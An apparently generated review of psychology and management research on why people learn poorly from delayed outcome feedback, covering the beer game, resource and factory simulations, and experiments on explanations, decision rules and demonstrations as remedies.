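# Interventions that improve learning when outcome feedback is delayed

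## Why outcomes that arrive late are hard to learn from

In a dynamic decision task, a person makes a series of linked decisions while the situation changes, partly because of their earlier decisions. Examples include running a warehouse, managing a fishery and planning a company's investment. People in such jobs learn mostly from outcome feedback, which is information about results alone, such as the cost, the profit or whether a judgment proved right. They learn well from this feedback when it comes at once and has one obvious cause, but badly when it arrives weeks or years after the decisions behind it. Researchers in psychology and management have spent decades testing ways to help, including explaining the system beforehand, teaching a rule, improving the display and reviewing the attempt afterwards. More recently, the same problem has affected people who judge the work of long-running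 AI agents, because they often have to approve it before anyone can see its results.

Most of the experiments use simulations, which compress months into an hour and let the researcher work out how well a player could have done. In these experiments, a stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as beer in a warehouse, fish in the sea or money in an account. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains. Managers can rarely set a stock directly, so they change a flow and wait. The delay is the time between the decision and its effect on the stock.

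### The beer game

MIT developed the Beer Distribution Game to teach management students about economic dynamics, and by 1987 it had been in use for nearly three decades. A team of four runs a supply chain, with one player each as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week every player ships beer to the next player down the chain and orders more from the next one up. Orders and shipments both take time, so a case arrives about three or four weeks after it is ordered, or later if the supplier has run out. Each case in storage costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Players cannot confer, and only the retailer sees what the customers buy.

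Customers buy four cases of beer a week until week 5, then eight a week for the rest of the game. The teams turn this single increase into a long swing. Inventories run out one after another up the supply chain, everyone orders heavily, and backlogs build. Then the beer arrives all at once and keeps arriving. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1989, the management scholar John Sterman found that factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, against customer demand of eight, and that a full cycle took about 21 weeks.

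Sterman had records of 48 games and kept the eleven without serious bookkeeping errors. Their 44 players were MIT students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, and business executives. The messiest records tended to come from the most expensive games, so the sample leans slightly towards people who played well. Their teams still spent $2,028 on average. The game is too complicated for anyone to calculate the best policy, so Sterman used a simple ordering rule as a benchmark. He gave it only the information that players have and searched by simulation for its cheapest settings, which brought the cost to $204. The best policy could not cost more than that, so the tenfold gap may understate how far the players fell short of it.

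### What the players were doing

Sterman proposed that players start from the demand they expect and then adjust for what they lack. In plain notation:

order = expected demand + *a* × [(target stock − stock) + *b* × (target on order − on order)]

Orders cannot fall below zero. "On order" means everything the player has ordered and not yet received. *a* is the share of any gap that the player tries to close in one week, and *b* is the weight the player gives to goods on order, compared with goods on the shelf. At *b* = 1 the player counts goods on order as fully as goods on the shelf, and at *b* = 0 the player ignores them until they arrive. Sterman compares a player with *b* = 0 to a restaurant customer who, still hungry, orders another dinner each time the waiter passes.

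He then estimated the numbers for each player from the orders they had placed. The rule accounted for 71% of the variation in orders on average, which is a lot for a formula with four adjustable numbers. The average *b* was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players gave goods on order more than two-thirds of their proper weight. The average *a* was 0.26. Both numbers equal 1 in the benchmark rule. Someone who counts everything in transit can close the whole gap at once, because they will not order for the same gap again next week.

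Two factories in Sterman's sample show the difference. The factory manager on team Grizzly had an *a* of 0.65 and a *b* of zero, so this player ignored goods already on order. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, the player's own orders rose from 4 to 50, and the factory later held 69 surplus cases. The factory manager on team Suds faced a larger rise in the distributor's orders, to 50 cases, but counted goods on order in full. This player cut orders before the backlog peaked, because enough beer to clear it was already in production.

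Carelessness explains little of the cost. When Sterman ran simulations that replaced the players with rules estimated from their own decisions, which removed their week-to-week inconsistency, costs fell by only about 5%. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from policies that people applied fairly steadily, the kind that experience ought to correct.

### A worked example

A smaller example with one manager shows why experience does not correct it. Customers buy 4 units a week and delivery takes 3 weeks. The manager wants 12 units in stock and has 6. Keeping 4 units arriving every week requires 12 on order, but the manager has 18 on order, due to arrive at 6 a week. The manager closes half of any gap each week, so *a* = 0.5.

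With *b* = 1, the shortfall of 6 on the shelf and the excess of 6 in transit cancel out, so the order is 4 + 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 4. The order remains 4 every week after that, and stock rises to 12 and stays there.

With *b* = 0, the manager considers only the half-empty shelf and orders 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, then 6, then 5. The table shows both managers, with stock counted at the start of each week.

| Week | Stock (*b* = 1) | Order (*b* = 1) | Stock (*b* = 0) | Order (*b* = 0) | Arriving that week (*b* = 0) |
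|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 12 | 4 | 15 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 17 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 7 | 12 | 4 | 18 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 18 | 1 | 2.5 |

The surplus of 6 arose because the manager covered the original shortfall twice, ordering 3, 2 and 1 units more than demand to fill a gap that goods in transit were about to fill anyway. After stock reaches 18, the small orders of weeks 5 to 8 arrive, and by week 14 stock is below 5, lower than where it began, even though customers have bought exactly 4 units every week. With Sterman's average *b* of 0.34 and everything else the same, a manager would order roughly 6, 5 and 4, and stock would peak at about 15.

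To the manager, the surplus seems to appear without cause. The two stock columns are identical through the start of week 4, so the bad policy gives the same results as the good one for as long as the overordering lasts. In week 4 stock is on target and the manager orders exactly what customers buy, but a week later there are 3 units too many. The manager cuts the order below demand, then cuts it again, and stock keeps rising. Anyone who expects this week's result to reflect this week's action will look for another cause, most obviously the supplier or the customers.

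Players of the beer game tend to blame customer demand for the swings in their orders. After each game, Sterman asked them to sketch what they thought customers had been buying. Most drew a wave that rose from 4 cases to a peak between 12 and 40 and then collapsed. When he revealed the true pattern, some refused to believe it. Few suggested that their own decisions had produced the swing. Their error was partly excusable, because distributors and factory managers do receive orders that surge and collapse when players closer to the customer make the same ordering mistake. The players proposed better forecasting of customer demand, but even a perfect forecast would not have stopped a player who ignored goods on order from ordering too much.

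Sterman calls the whole pattern misperception of feedback. People fail to account for actions they have started that have not yet taken effect, and they overlook how much their own decisions shape the conditions they later face. In their mental model of what causes what, events come from outside and managers react to them.

Large cycles also appeared in an earlier, simpler test without the game's four players, ban on talking or time pressure. In that test, described in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989), one person made the investment decisions for a simulated economy, with perfect information and as much time as they liked for each decision. A version of the same rule explained 85% of the variation in people's decisions.

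### Two obstacles to learning

Even if the manager in the example suspects the earlier orders, he or she still has to work out which of many past actions produced the result, a problem called credit assignment. Stock in week 7 is everything that has ever arrived minus everything sold. The orders that caused the surplus were for 7, 6 and 5 units, none of them extreme. The manager placed them four to six weeks earlier and had made other decisions since. In the beer game, stock also depends on what three other people ordered and on whether the supplier had any beer to send. Companies face a more diffuse version of this problem. Hazhir Rahmandad points out in his 2008 study *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* that a firm's past actions affect its present results through resources and capabilities that change slowly, while formal theories of organisational learning typically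 assume that the payoff follows the action immediately.

The other obstacle is that results reflect both old and new decisions, so people misjudge a change of policy. Suppose the manager in the table sees the mistake at the start of week 5 and immediately starts counting goods on order in full. Stock still rises from 15 to 17 to 18, because nothing ordered in week 5 or later can reach the shelf before week 8. The correct policy therefore appears to be failing for three weeks, while the bad one had earlier appeared to succeed for three weeks. A manager who judges each policy by the results that arrive while it is in force will drop the good one and keep the bad one, even if those results are more frequent or more precise.

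People who cannot tell what worked rely instead on quick payoffs and their initial beliefs. Rahmandad and Gary, in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, ran two experiments with a simulated service firm and varied how long a strategy took to show its full effects. Longer delays drew people, including experienced managers, towards strategies that paid off quickly, even when a slower one was better. Delay and uncertainty also led people to stick with their initial beliefs. The managers trusted theirs more, and they did worse than the general participants when the simulated firm did not fit those beliefs.

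### Delay and feedback strength

The beer game combines several difficulties, so it cannot show how much harm each one does. Diehl (1989) tried to separate two of them in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*. Players set production for 30 periods to hold an inventory steady. Production also had a side effect on sales, and Diehl varied its strength (strong, weak or absent), its direction (upward or downward) and its delay (none, two periods or four). He told the players the settings before every trial and scored them by dividing the lowest possible cost by their actual cost, so a perfect score was 1. The average score was 0.70 with no side effect and between 0.44 and 0.56 with the strongest side effects. The length of the delay made no detectable difference.

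That last result is weaker than it looks because only nine people finished the experiment and only the side effect was delayed. Production reached the inventory without the delay that beer game players have to allow for.

Özgün and Barlas (2012), in *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, found nearly the reverse. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated T-shirt factory, with the goal of bringing inventory to 200 and keeping it there. Eight students played versions in which production responded 2 to 11 days late. Another eight played versions with a feedback loop that pushed inventory away from the target, more strongly the further it had strayed. Özgün and Barlas subtracted the deviation that even perfect play could not avoid, so that players were not penalized for the delay itself. Delay still made results clearly worse, but the feedback loop did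 not, even at its strongest.

The two experiments conflict less than their main findings suggest. In the T-shirt factory, the feedback loop had no effect near the target, and players got there quickly, so it hardly affected them. In Diehl's experiment, the side effect operated all the time. His players also knew how long each delay was, whereas the students knew only that there was one. A later study, *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995), examined both delay and feedback strength again. Özgün and Barlas list it among the studies in which longer delays hurt performance and among those in which feedback strength mattered. Together, these results suggest that either factor can hurt performance on its own, and that how much it does depends on whether players can see or avoid it.

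### A fishery with one owner

People who know an industry are not immune to these problems. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes (1998) tested 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, on a simulated fish stock that nobody had yet fished. Overfishing is usually explained by the tragedy of the commons, in which each boat takes the whole gain from an extra catch but shares the loss with everyone else. Moxnes removed that motive by having each participant manage the fishery alone, with exclusive rights to it, so that any harm to the stock fell on the person who caused it.

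Participants still overbuilt their fleets, with average capacity 60% too high, and the fish stock ended up 15% below its best level. Moxnes considers misperception of feedback the likely cause, and the structure of the task is consistent with this. Fleets and fish stocks both respond slowly. An untouched fish population can supply large catches for a while as it is run down, and those catches look like a reason to build more boats. By the time catches shrink, the boats have already been built. The experiment does not rule out shared access as a cause of real overfishing, but it does show that sole ownership and professional background together were not enough to prevent it.

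### What a remedy can improve

Help can change three things, and one can change without the others. The first is performance while the help is available. A calculator that showed players the beer game order with *b* = 1 would cut costs from the first week, even for a player who understood nothing about supply chains.

Knowledge of the system means being able to say what affects what, and after how long. Scores are a poor guide to this knowledge. In Mark Paich and John Sterman's 1993 experiment *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people repeatedly managed a new product through its growth. Their results improved with practice, but they gained no insight into why the market boomed and collapsed. Knowledge can also fail to produce good results. Students who played the delayed versions of the T-shirt factory later described strategies that Özgün and Barlas judged sensible,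 but the students did badly because they did not know how long the delay was.

Later performance without the help can be measured as retention, on the same task after an interval, or as transfer, on a different task or under changed conditions. Özgün and Barlas had every student play the simplest version of the factory game, with no delay, at the start and end of the session. Students who spent the time between on the feedback loop or on uneven machine capacity did better on the simple game the second time. Those who spent it on delays improved at the delayed games but did no better on the simple game than they had at the start. This could not be seen in their training scores, and was found only because Özgün and Barlas had them play again without the delays.

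## Explaining how the system works beforehand

One remedy for delayed feedback is to explain the system before the task begins, so that people don't have to infer how it works from the results. Researchers call any help given at this stage feedforward. A structural explanation is feedforward that describes what affects what, how strongly, and after what delay. This lets people predict when a decision will take effect, instead of waiting for the result and then looking for its cause.

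A simulated sugar factory shows how much such an explanation could be worth. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, helped to make it a standard task in psychology. Players choose how many workers to employ each turn and try to keep output at 9,000 tons. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule behind it, with workers counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons:

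new output = 2 × workers − last output

Both numbers run from 1 to 12, and on about two-thirds of turns the program also moves output one step up or down at random. Without the random steps, if the last output was 6, a player who hires 900 workers gets 2 × 9 − 6 = 12. If the player keeps the same 900 workers, output alternates between 6 and 12, and the player has no obvious reason to suspect that the previous output is involved. Someone who knows the rule can calculate that the right workforce is halfway between the last output of 6 and the target of 9, which is 7.5, or 750 workers. Hiring either 700 or 800 will bring output within 1,000 tons of the target, which is close enough to score.

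Explanations have worked less reliably in experiments than this arithmetic suggests. Their success has depended on how much they covered, whether people applied them when making decisions, and what people already believed.

### Warning of a delay and explaining it

The warehouse manager who ordered too much could be given, at minimum, a warning that deliveries take time. An account of the delay would add that each order arrives three weeks later, so the next three deliveries are already fixed. A full structural explanation would also cover weekly sales, so the manager could work out that the goods already on order would bring stock up to its target.

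*In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, by Hsiao and Richardson, reviews 33 experiments published between 1978 and 1997, and the results suggest that warning people about delays is not enough. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, players fought simulated forest fires, and telling them about the delays beforehand did not improve their results. Two other experiments explained both the structure of the task and how its delays worked, and both performance and knowledge improved. Berry and Broadbent's 1988 experiment used a simulated conversation, and Wang's 1994 experiment used a capital investment task. Because the tasks differed, however, the fire experiment may have had worse results because a spreading fire is harder to manage than a conversation. A firmer test would use the same task and give different groups no explanation, a warning about the delays, or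 a full explanation.

There is still good reason to expect a bare warning of a delay to fail, because different kinds of delay call for different corrections. *Heuristics in dynamic decision making* (Brehmer and Elg) distinguishes three kinds, which look identical to the person deciding because in each case time passes before a result appears. Dead time is the wait before the system starts to respond. A time constant is the time an action needs to take effect, such as a fire crew's journey. An information delay is the time between an effect and the report of it. A fire chief who gets late reports has to allow for the fire already being larger than it looks, while one with slow crews has to allow for how much it will grow before they arrive.

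People find some delays easier to handle than others. Brehmer and Nählinder, in *Achieving what cannot be done*, report that players in earlier fire-fighting experiments coped with travel time by sending many crews quickly, but had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. They suggest that this is because players can watch a crew travel across the screen but have to infer the other delays. Even with travel time, players were far from precise. In the paper's first experiment, ten students sent an average of 3.2 crews to nearby fires that needed one, and 4.2 to distant fires that needed four.

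People do not seem to learn the length of a delay by watching it. Brehmer and Elg told 46 students that every fire in a simulation needed either one crew or two, and that they had to learn to tell which. The students had to judge the speeds of the fire and crews by eye. They watched the correct solution play out after each wrong choice, but did not improve significantly over 60 fires. They tended to send more crews than necessary, which Brehmer and Elg call "better safe than sorry". This is sensible when the delay is unknown and sending an extra crew does little harm, but it would be a poor strategy in the warehouse, where the equivalent is ordering too much.

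### Relations that are hard to see

The simulated conversation in Berry and Broadbent's experiments lets researchers vary how visible a relation is. In the task, as Geddes (1997) describes it in *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning*, a computer person has one of twelve moods, from Very Rude to Loving. The player replies with a mood of their own, and a hidden rule sets the computer person's next mood. Players usually have to bring the computer person to a particular mood, such as Polite, and keep it there.

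Berry and Broadbent concluded in 1988 that people's ability to explain what they had learned depended crucially on how visible the link between action and result was. They compared a version of a game in which the player's choice took effect immediately with one in which it took effect late. According to Hsiao and Richardson, telling players to search for the rule improved their control when the effect was immediate and worsened it when the effect was delayed. This is probably because people test their guesses by comparing each result with the action they have just taken. When the effect is delayed, they match results with the wrong actions, so the harder they look for a rule, the more false patterns they can find. Explaining the delay tells them which action to compare with each result.

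Geddes found that learning depended on people's goals as well as on how visible the rule was. In his experiments, people whose only goal was to find the pattern could learn even the poorly visible rule and describe it perfectly. People who also had to reach a particular mood remembered individual cases instead. Trying to get good results seems to have interfered with learning how the system worked. Managers nearly always have to get good results, which strengthens the case for explaining the system before the task, or at least for a period of exploration in which results do not count.

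People can also know an explanation without using it. In 1984, Berry and Broadbent found across three experiments that practice improved people's control of a system but not their answers to questions about it, while verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction improved control only when people also had to explain their decisions aloud as they made them. Thinking aloud without instruction had no effect. Hsiao and Richardson add that uninstructed players talked about their decisions in very general terms, while instructed players usually gave reasons based on specific rules. Speaking may therefore have made people apply what they had been taught when they needed it. In later experiments in the same review, however, thinking aloud helped without instruction when players saw numbers without a graph, or when they had 200 turns instead of 40.

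In *The combination of explicit and implicit learning processes in task control* (1987), Berry and Broadbent distinguished direct relations, such as that between workers and sugar output, from crossed relations between things that do not seem to belong together, such as sugar output and a person's mood. According to Hsiao and Richardson, information about the task improved people's knowledge of the direct relations only, and did not improve their performance. The information apparently helped most with the relations that were easiest to guess.

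In Hsiao and Richardson's review, information about a system's structure improved performance in four sets of experiments, including Berry and Broadbent's from 1988, but not in Berry and Broadbent's experiments from 1984 and 1987. The review does not always report the original studies accurately. It also lists the 1984 work among studies in which instruction failed to improve people's answers, although Berry and Broadbent reported that it did improve them. One of the four successes was a social welfare simulation that Maxwell tested in 1995. His students benefited more from decision rules, which set out what to do but not necessarily why, than from information about structure. Two days of training in simulation techniques and general knowledge of social welfare made no difference, which suggests that an explanation has to be about the particular system people will manage.

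### A resource with an unknown growth rate

Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009), in *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, measured what it is worth to know one important relation. They asked 121 people to manage a stock modelled on a fishery, though they avoided any mention of fish. Each person made 100 decisions about how much to take, and whatever was left then grew according to this rule:

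growth = 1.5 × stock left × (1 − stock left / 1,000)

The stock doesn't grow when it is empty or when it is full, at 1,000 units. It grows most, by 375 units, when it stands at 500. The best plan is therefore to take 500 units on the first turn, 375 on each later turn, and everything on the last. This yields 38,125 units. Hey and colleagues scored people by the share of this maximum they collected.

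Some participants had an on-screen calculator that showed how much the stock would grow after any amount they considered taking. Some saw the exact size of the stock, while others saw a figure that could be up to 25% too high or too low. Hey and colleagues worked out what a cautious, consistent strategy could achieve with the same information.

| Growth calculator | Stock figure | People | Average score | Cautious strategy |
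|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Exact | 25 | 87% | 100% |
| Yes | Inexact | 35 | 73% | 99.7% |
| No | Exact | 31 | 66% | 98.6% |
| No | Inexact | 30 | 40% | 85.4% |

The calculator raised scores by about 28 percentage points and the exact stock figure by about 21. People with exact figures but no calculator could have found the best stock by experiment. They could have reduced the stock in steps while growth kept rising, then gone back and tried smaller steps once growth fell. That method loses only 1.4% of the maximum (last column), yet people in this group lost 34%. The calculator therefore helped mainly by sparing people a search that they could have done but did not do well.

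The calculator also seems to have corrected a particular mistake. Half of the people with neither kind of help took almost nothing and kept the stock near 1,000, where it barely grew. Five of the 31 people with exact figures alone did the same, but nobody with the calculator did. Hey and colleagues suggest that the people with no help assumed a larger stock would always grow faster. Anyone who tried taking nothing from a full stock would have seen zero growth.

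People who got help with growth still made other errors. Nine of the 25 people with full information let the stock swing up and down, although a steady catch would have earned them more. Three people who had the calculator but inexact stock figures wiped out the resource within 19 turns, because they took slightly less than the stock shown on their screen but more than the actual stock.

This experiment only partly tests explaining a system beforehand, because the calculator stayed available throughout and showed the consequences of one turn, not the whole growth rule. Growth also followed each decision without a long delay. The result supports giving people a relation they would otherwise have to discover, but it does not show whether they would have remembered and used it without the calculator.

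### Fuller explanations

Sterman's simulated investment economy is a test closer to the managers' problem. Players had complete information but still did poorly, so Sterman blamed misperception of feedback. Bois, in *Decision Support within Complex Systems*, objects that players can have information on a screen without understanding it. He cites Howie and others (2000), who tested players' knowledge of this economy and found it far from complete both before and after play. If players never understood the system, poor instructions could explain some of what looks like a deep failure of judgment.

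Players of this game have to match production capacity to demand. Capacity starts at 500, and a tenth of it wears out every two years. In year 4, orders from the rest of the economy rise from 450 to 500. Capacity must then cover those 500 orders and replace the tenth that wears out, so players need capacity = 500 + 0.1 × capacity, or about 556. Players who do not see this watch the backlog of orders grow, build far too much capacity, then stop ordering and run short again.

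Bois wrote an on-screen tutorial on the display and the idea of equilibrium, with questions and immediate feedback. He randomly assigned 150 students to the tutorial or the original instructions, and gave some in each group a decision rule on a card. Students who took the tutorial did better on average over two scored games, though the difference was not statistically significant in either game alone. Afterwards, Bois asked students whether they had done their best. The tutorial had a clear effect among the half who agreed most strongly and no detectable effect among the rest.

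This experiment is weak evidence that an explanation helps only people who make an effort to use it, though the idea is plausible. Students rated their effort after they had played, and those who had done well may have remembered trying harder. Bois also removed twelve students with extremely bad scores because they might not have understood the task. A good tutorial should prevent such misunderstandings, so removing these students may have hidden part of the tutorial's effect.

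More explanation can also hurt performance. In the dissertation *Decision making in dynamic environments*, people played nine rounds of a computerised management game after either normal or extensive instructions. Those given extensive instructions scored higher on a test of how the game worked but earned less money. Two possible reasons discussed in the dissertation are that they had too much to keep in mind, or that they held on to their earlier picture of the system even where it was wrong.

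### Explanations that meet a wrong belief

In a 1994 passage that Hey and colleagues quote, Sterman distinguished two deficiencies: people's mental models of cause and effect are much simpler than the systems themselves, and people cannot work out how even a moderately complicated model will behave over time. Explaining a system's structure can correct people's mental models without making them better at drawing conclusions from those models.

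Accumulation is the most basic case. Suppose that 10 units of carbon dioxide enter the atmosphere each year and 5 leave it. If emissions fall to 8 and removal stays the same, the amount in the atmosphere still rises by 3 units a year, and it stops rising only when emissions fall to 5. Many people expect the amount to fall when emissions fall, because they assume that a stock moves in the same direction as its inflow. They can make this mistake even if they accept every part of the explanation (emissions add to the stock, natural processes remove from it).

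Analogy and confrontation both seem useful here. An analogy gives people a case in which their intuition is already right. For example, people know that turning the tap down a little won't empty a bath if water still runs in faster than it drains. A confrontation gives people a reason to doubt their belief. The teacher asks for a prediction, then shows how it differs from what the stock would actually do. People who steer simulated emissions towards a target level of carbon dioxide tend to overshoot it, and teaching that combines an analogy with a confrontation has shown promise in reducing that error. Hey's calculator may have worked partly as a confrontation, since it showed zero growth to people who expected a full stock to grow fastest.

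Wrong beliefs about a system can stop people from learning anything about how it works. Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, describes an experiment by Beckmann in which people controlled a system with three inputs and three outputs. Some saw an abstract machine with dials and gauges. Others saw a cherry tree that followed the same equations, with water, light and warmth as inputs and cherries, leaves and insects as outputs. People learned a significant amount about the machine but nothing about the tree. Buchner attributes this to people keeping their mistaken ideas about trees and taking in nothing new.

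Explanations can work better when their terms are meaningful to the learner. Sanderson (1989), in *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, tested a simple task based on equations, and Hsiao and Richardson report that giving people the bare formula did not reliably help. Performance improved when the formula's terms also had a meaning. Familiar labels probably help when they suggest the right relation and hurt when they suggest a wrong one. Someone explaining a system to experienced managers therefore needs to find out what those managers already believe about it.

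### What knowledge tests measure

Researchers often judge an explanation by asking people questions about the system afterwards, but the answers can be a poor guide to how well people control it. In some of Berry and Broadbent's groups in 1984, the people who controlled the system best gave the worst answers. One interpretation is that people have two ways of learning. One is deliberate and produces knowledge they can state, while in the other they gradually absorb which things tend to go together.

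Buchner, Funke and Berry offered a simpler interpretation. The sugar factory has 144 possible combinations of last output and workforce. A good player reaches the target and stays near it, so they see only a few of these combinations, while a poor player sees many more. If players are then tested on combinations from the whole range, the poor player may have seen more of the answers.

Buchner and colleagues tested this with 38 students, who played two blocks of 30 turns and then answered 12 questions. In the second block, students who were on target more often had met fewer different combinations (a correlation of −0.40), and those who had met more combinations answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students got 56% of the questions right when they had met the combination and 39% when they had not. The correlation between being on target and answering correctly was −0.10, too small to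 distinguish from zero. It became strongly negative when the researchers set aside ten students who had mostly done very well or very badly at both, but part of that change came from using the same two scores to choose which students to set aside.

A second experiment showed that meeting more combinations is not enough to improve learning. One group of students had the same production target throughout, and another had a new target in each of three blocks. The students with changing targets met more combinations (39.5 on average, against 31.1) but answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly (8.2, against 9.7). The results supported the simpler interpretation, that people who have met more combinations answer more questions correctly, only in the group with one target.

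The dispute is partly about what a fair test would be. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, point out that asking people to describe what they know is an insensitive test, because they may fail to retrieve knowledge they hold with little confidence. Shanks and St. John, whose argument they discuss, want a test to ask for exactly the knowledge that produced the performance and to be sensitive enough to detect all of it. Dienes and Berry would also test whether people know that they know, for example by checking whether their confidence matches their accuracy. Practice also matters. Sanderson found that control and knowledge improved together when people had enough time, in some cases two days, though she also measured knowledge differently.

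These problems make it hard to interpret any correlation between an accurate mental model and good results. A positive correlation might mean that understanding improves decisions, or that people who try harder both learn more and play better. In Bois's experiment, students who said they had done their best scored 60% on the knowledge test, against 50% for the others, and they also managed the economy better. The correlation can even turn negative when success limits what people see, as in the sugar factory. Randomly assigning people to receive an explanation removes the problem of effort, but researchers still need to measure knowledge and performance separately, since the extensive instructions in the management game raised knowledge but lowered performance.

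## Giving decision rules, expert advice and demonstrations

A structural explanation leaves people to work out what to do. Other kinds of feedforward give them a policy directly, either as a decision rule or as a demonstration by someone skilled. For example, the warehouse manager who ignored goods on order could use this rule each week: add the stock on the shelf to the goods on order, subtract the total from 24, and order 4 plus half of the result. The rule gives the right order of 4 in the first week, and the manager does not need to know where the 24 comes from.

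A person who starts with a good rule does not have to learn one from delayed results, but must understand it well enough to apply it and trust it enough to keep applying it while waiting for those results.

### Rules compared with causal training

*Mental Models and Dynamic Decision Making in a Simulation of Welfare Reform* (Andersen, Maxwell and colleagues, 1994) gave the first results from Maxwell's social welfare simulation, which directly compared rules with explanations. Students managed welfare reform in a large county for 20 simulated years. Good policies needed heavy spending early and saved money only later, so they looked bad at first. Each student received one of three kinds of training at random, practised for 90 minutes and then played one scored game. A score of 100 meant costs were the same as at the start, and lower scores were better.

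| Training | What students received | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal loops | An account of the feedback loops in the simulation | 20 | 105.3 |
| Time plots | Five strategies, with graphs of how the system responded to each | 18 | 104.3 |
| Rules of thumb | The same five strategies, with a table of overall results and simple rules about their effects | 14 | 94.9 |

The students with rules of thumb did significantly better than the other two groups, which did not differ detectably from each other. Knowing the five strategies cannot explain their advantage, because the students with time plots knew them too. The table and rules probably helped by making it easy to see which strategy was best, whereas the other students had to work this out from graphs or feedback loops. Students who knew more about causes did not get better results. Those who knew more about strategies had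 lower costs in the final year, but not lower average costs over the 20 years. Andersen and colleagues call their findings preliminary and the relations weak.

Hsiao and Richardson's later summary differs from this original account in two ways. They count the experiment as a success for information about structure, but every student received some training, so there was no untrained group to compare with the causal-loop group. They also describe the two days of earlier training, which made no difference, as general, but about half the students had spent those days on a four-player version of the same simulation, with about half of the time spent discussing what had happened. The earlier training's lack of effect therefore cannot be explained by its being about the wrong system.

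### A good rule that people abandoned

People do not always use a good rule when they have one. In the simulated investment economy, Bois gave about half of his students a card with a rule that George Richardson and John Rohrbaugh had developed:

order = 2 × depreciation + ½ × shortfall − capital already on order

Depreciation is the capacity that wears out each round. The shortfall is the amount by which the backlog of orders exceeds capacity, or zero if it does not. The last term makes the correction that most of Sterman's beer game players neglected. Someone who followed the card throughout would score 67. Lower scores are better, and the best possible is 19. Participants in the experiment typically scored about 550, whether or not they had the card.

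Students with the card did better on average over two scored games. They also did better in the second game alone, but there was no detectable difference in the first. As with Bois's tutorial, the benefit appeared only among the students who reported the most effort. Bois saw some students discard the card, some start the calculations and give up, and others follow it to the end.

The delay may have made the rule harder to trust. When demand rises in this game, new capacity takes several years to build, so the backlog grows at first even for someone who follows the rule. The card described the rule as advice from a reputable consultant and urged patience, but also told players they were free to ignore it. A player who expected quick results could easily have concluded that the consultant was wrong.

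### Learning from practised players

Skilled players can also teach others by describing their decisions. In work reviewed by Hsiao and Richardson, Stanley and colleagues (1989) gave learners transcripts of experienced players describing what they were doing. Transcripts of the whole session helped more than transcripts of a single block of turns. The researchers also chose extracts from the first block, the last block, and just before or after a player suddenly improved. In a further experiment, extracts from the last block helped significantly.

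Hsiao and Richardson take this to mean that players had developed fairly complete mental models by the end. The late extracts may have helped simply because they contained fewer mistakes. Either way, practised players could put at least some useful knowledge into words.

Skilled players can demonstrate a task even if they can't put what they know into words. In *Training Decisions from Experience with Decision-Making Games*, the psychologist Cleotilde Gonzalez describes an experiment from 2005 in which people ran a simulated water plant. Water arrived in tanks on a schedule unknown to them, and they had to switch pumps on and off to move it on before each tank's deadline. They could run only five pumps at a time, so using one could mean making another tank wait. The simulation kept running while they thought.

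Gonzalez compared four groups on the first day. The control group saw only their results, while a second group saw the results broken down into detailed steps. A third group played one trial and then watched a replay of their own performance. The last group also played one trial and then watched a replay of a highly skilled participant's trial. On the second day, everyone played under the same conditions, without this extra help.

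All four groups improved with practice. The group with detailed feedback did worse than the control group early on, probably because reading the feedback took time away from running the plant. The group that watched the skilled player moved ahead of the others about halfway through training and stayed ahead on the second day. Only this group did better than the control group once the help was gone.

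One replay group watched their own performance, and the other watched a skilled player's. Both could watch the plant without having to run it, so watching alone does not explain the gain, and what the skilled player did must have mattered. However, the second day tested retention, because the task had not changed. If water arrived on the same schedule as in the replay, people may have remembered particular moves instead of learning a policy they could use elsewhere. Gonzalez's account does not give the size of the advantage.

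Gonzalez explains the result with instance-based learning theory, which holds that people store each experience as a situation, a decision and a judgment of how well the decision turned out. When they meet a similar situation, they recall these examples and combine the results to estimate what each possible action is worth. If nothing similar comes to mind, they fall back on a general rule. A demonstration adds examples of good decisions without the learner having to make them, whereas replaying a poor performance strengthens the memory of poor decisions.

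The theory also suggests why a demonstration could be especially useful when results are late. The warehouse manager who ignored goods on order first saw a surplus just after ordering the correct 4 units. If the manager associates the two, a correct order will look like a mistake. By watching the better manager, the first manager would see the same order followed by steady stock. The first manager would also see someone order only 4 units in week 1, when the shelf was half empty, and would probably never have tried that alone.

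### General advice in fast-moving tasks

Written advice had less effect in a simulated battle. In *Feedforward Effects on Predictions in a Dynamic Battle Scenario*, Gonzalez, Martin and Hansberger (2006) had students with no military experience defend an airfield in a commercial video game. The students had to destroy the attacking force without losing more than a quarter of their own. Before each of ten battles, one group read ten tips written by an army lieutenant colonel who had 22 years' experience and knew the scenario.

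The tips did not reliably help the students win or predict more accurately whether they would win. In the last five battles, however, students with the tips won faster than those without. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that only the group with tips improved significantly over the ten battles, but the other group improved too, and the difference between the trends may be due to chance. The analysis covered only nine people in each group and left out two students who had lost every battle, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

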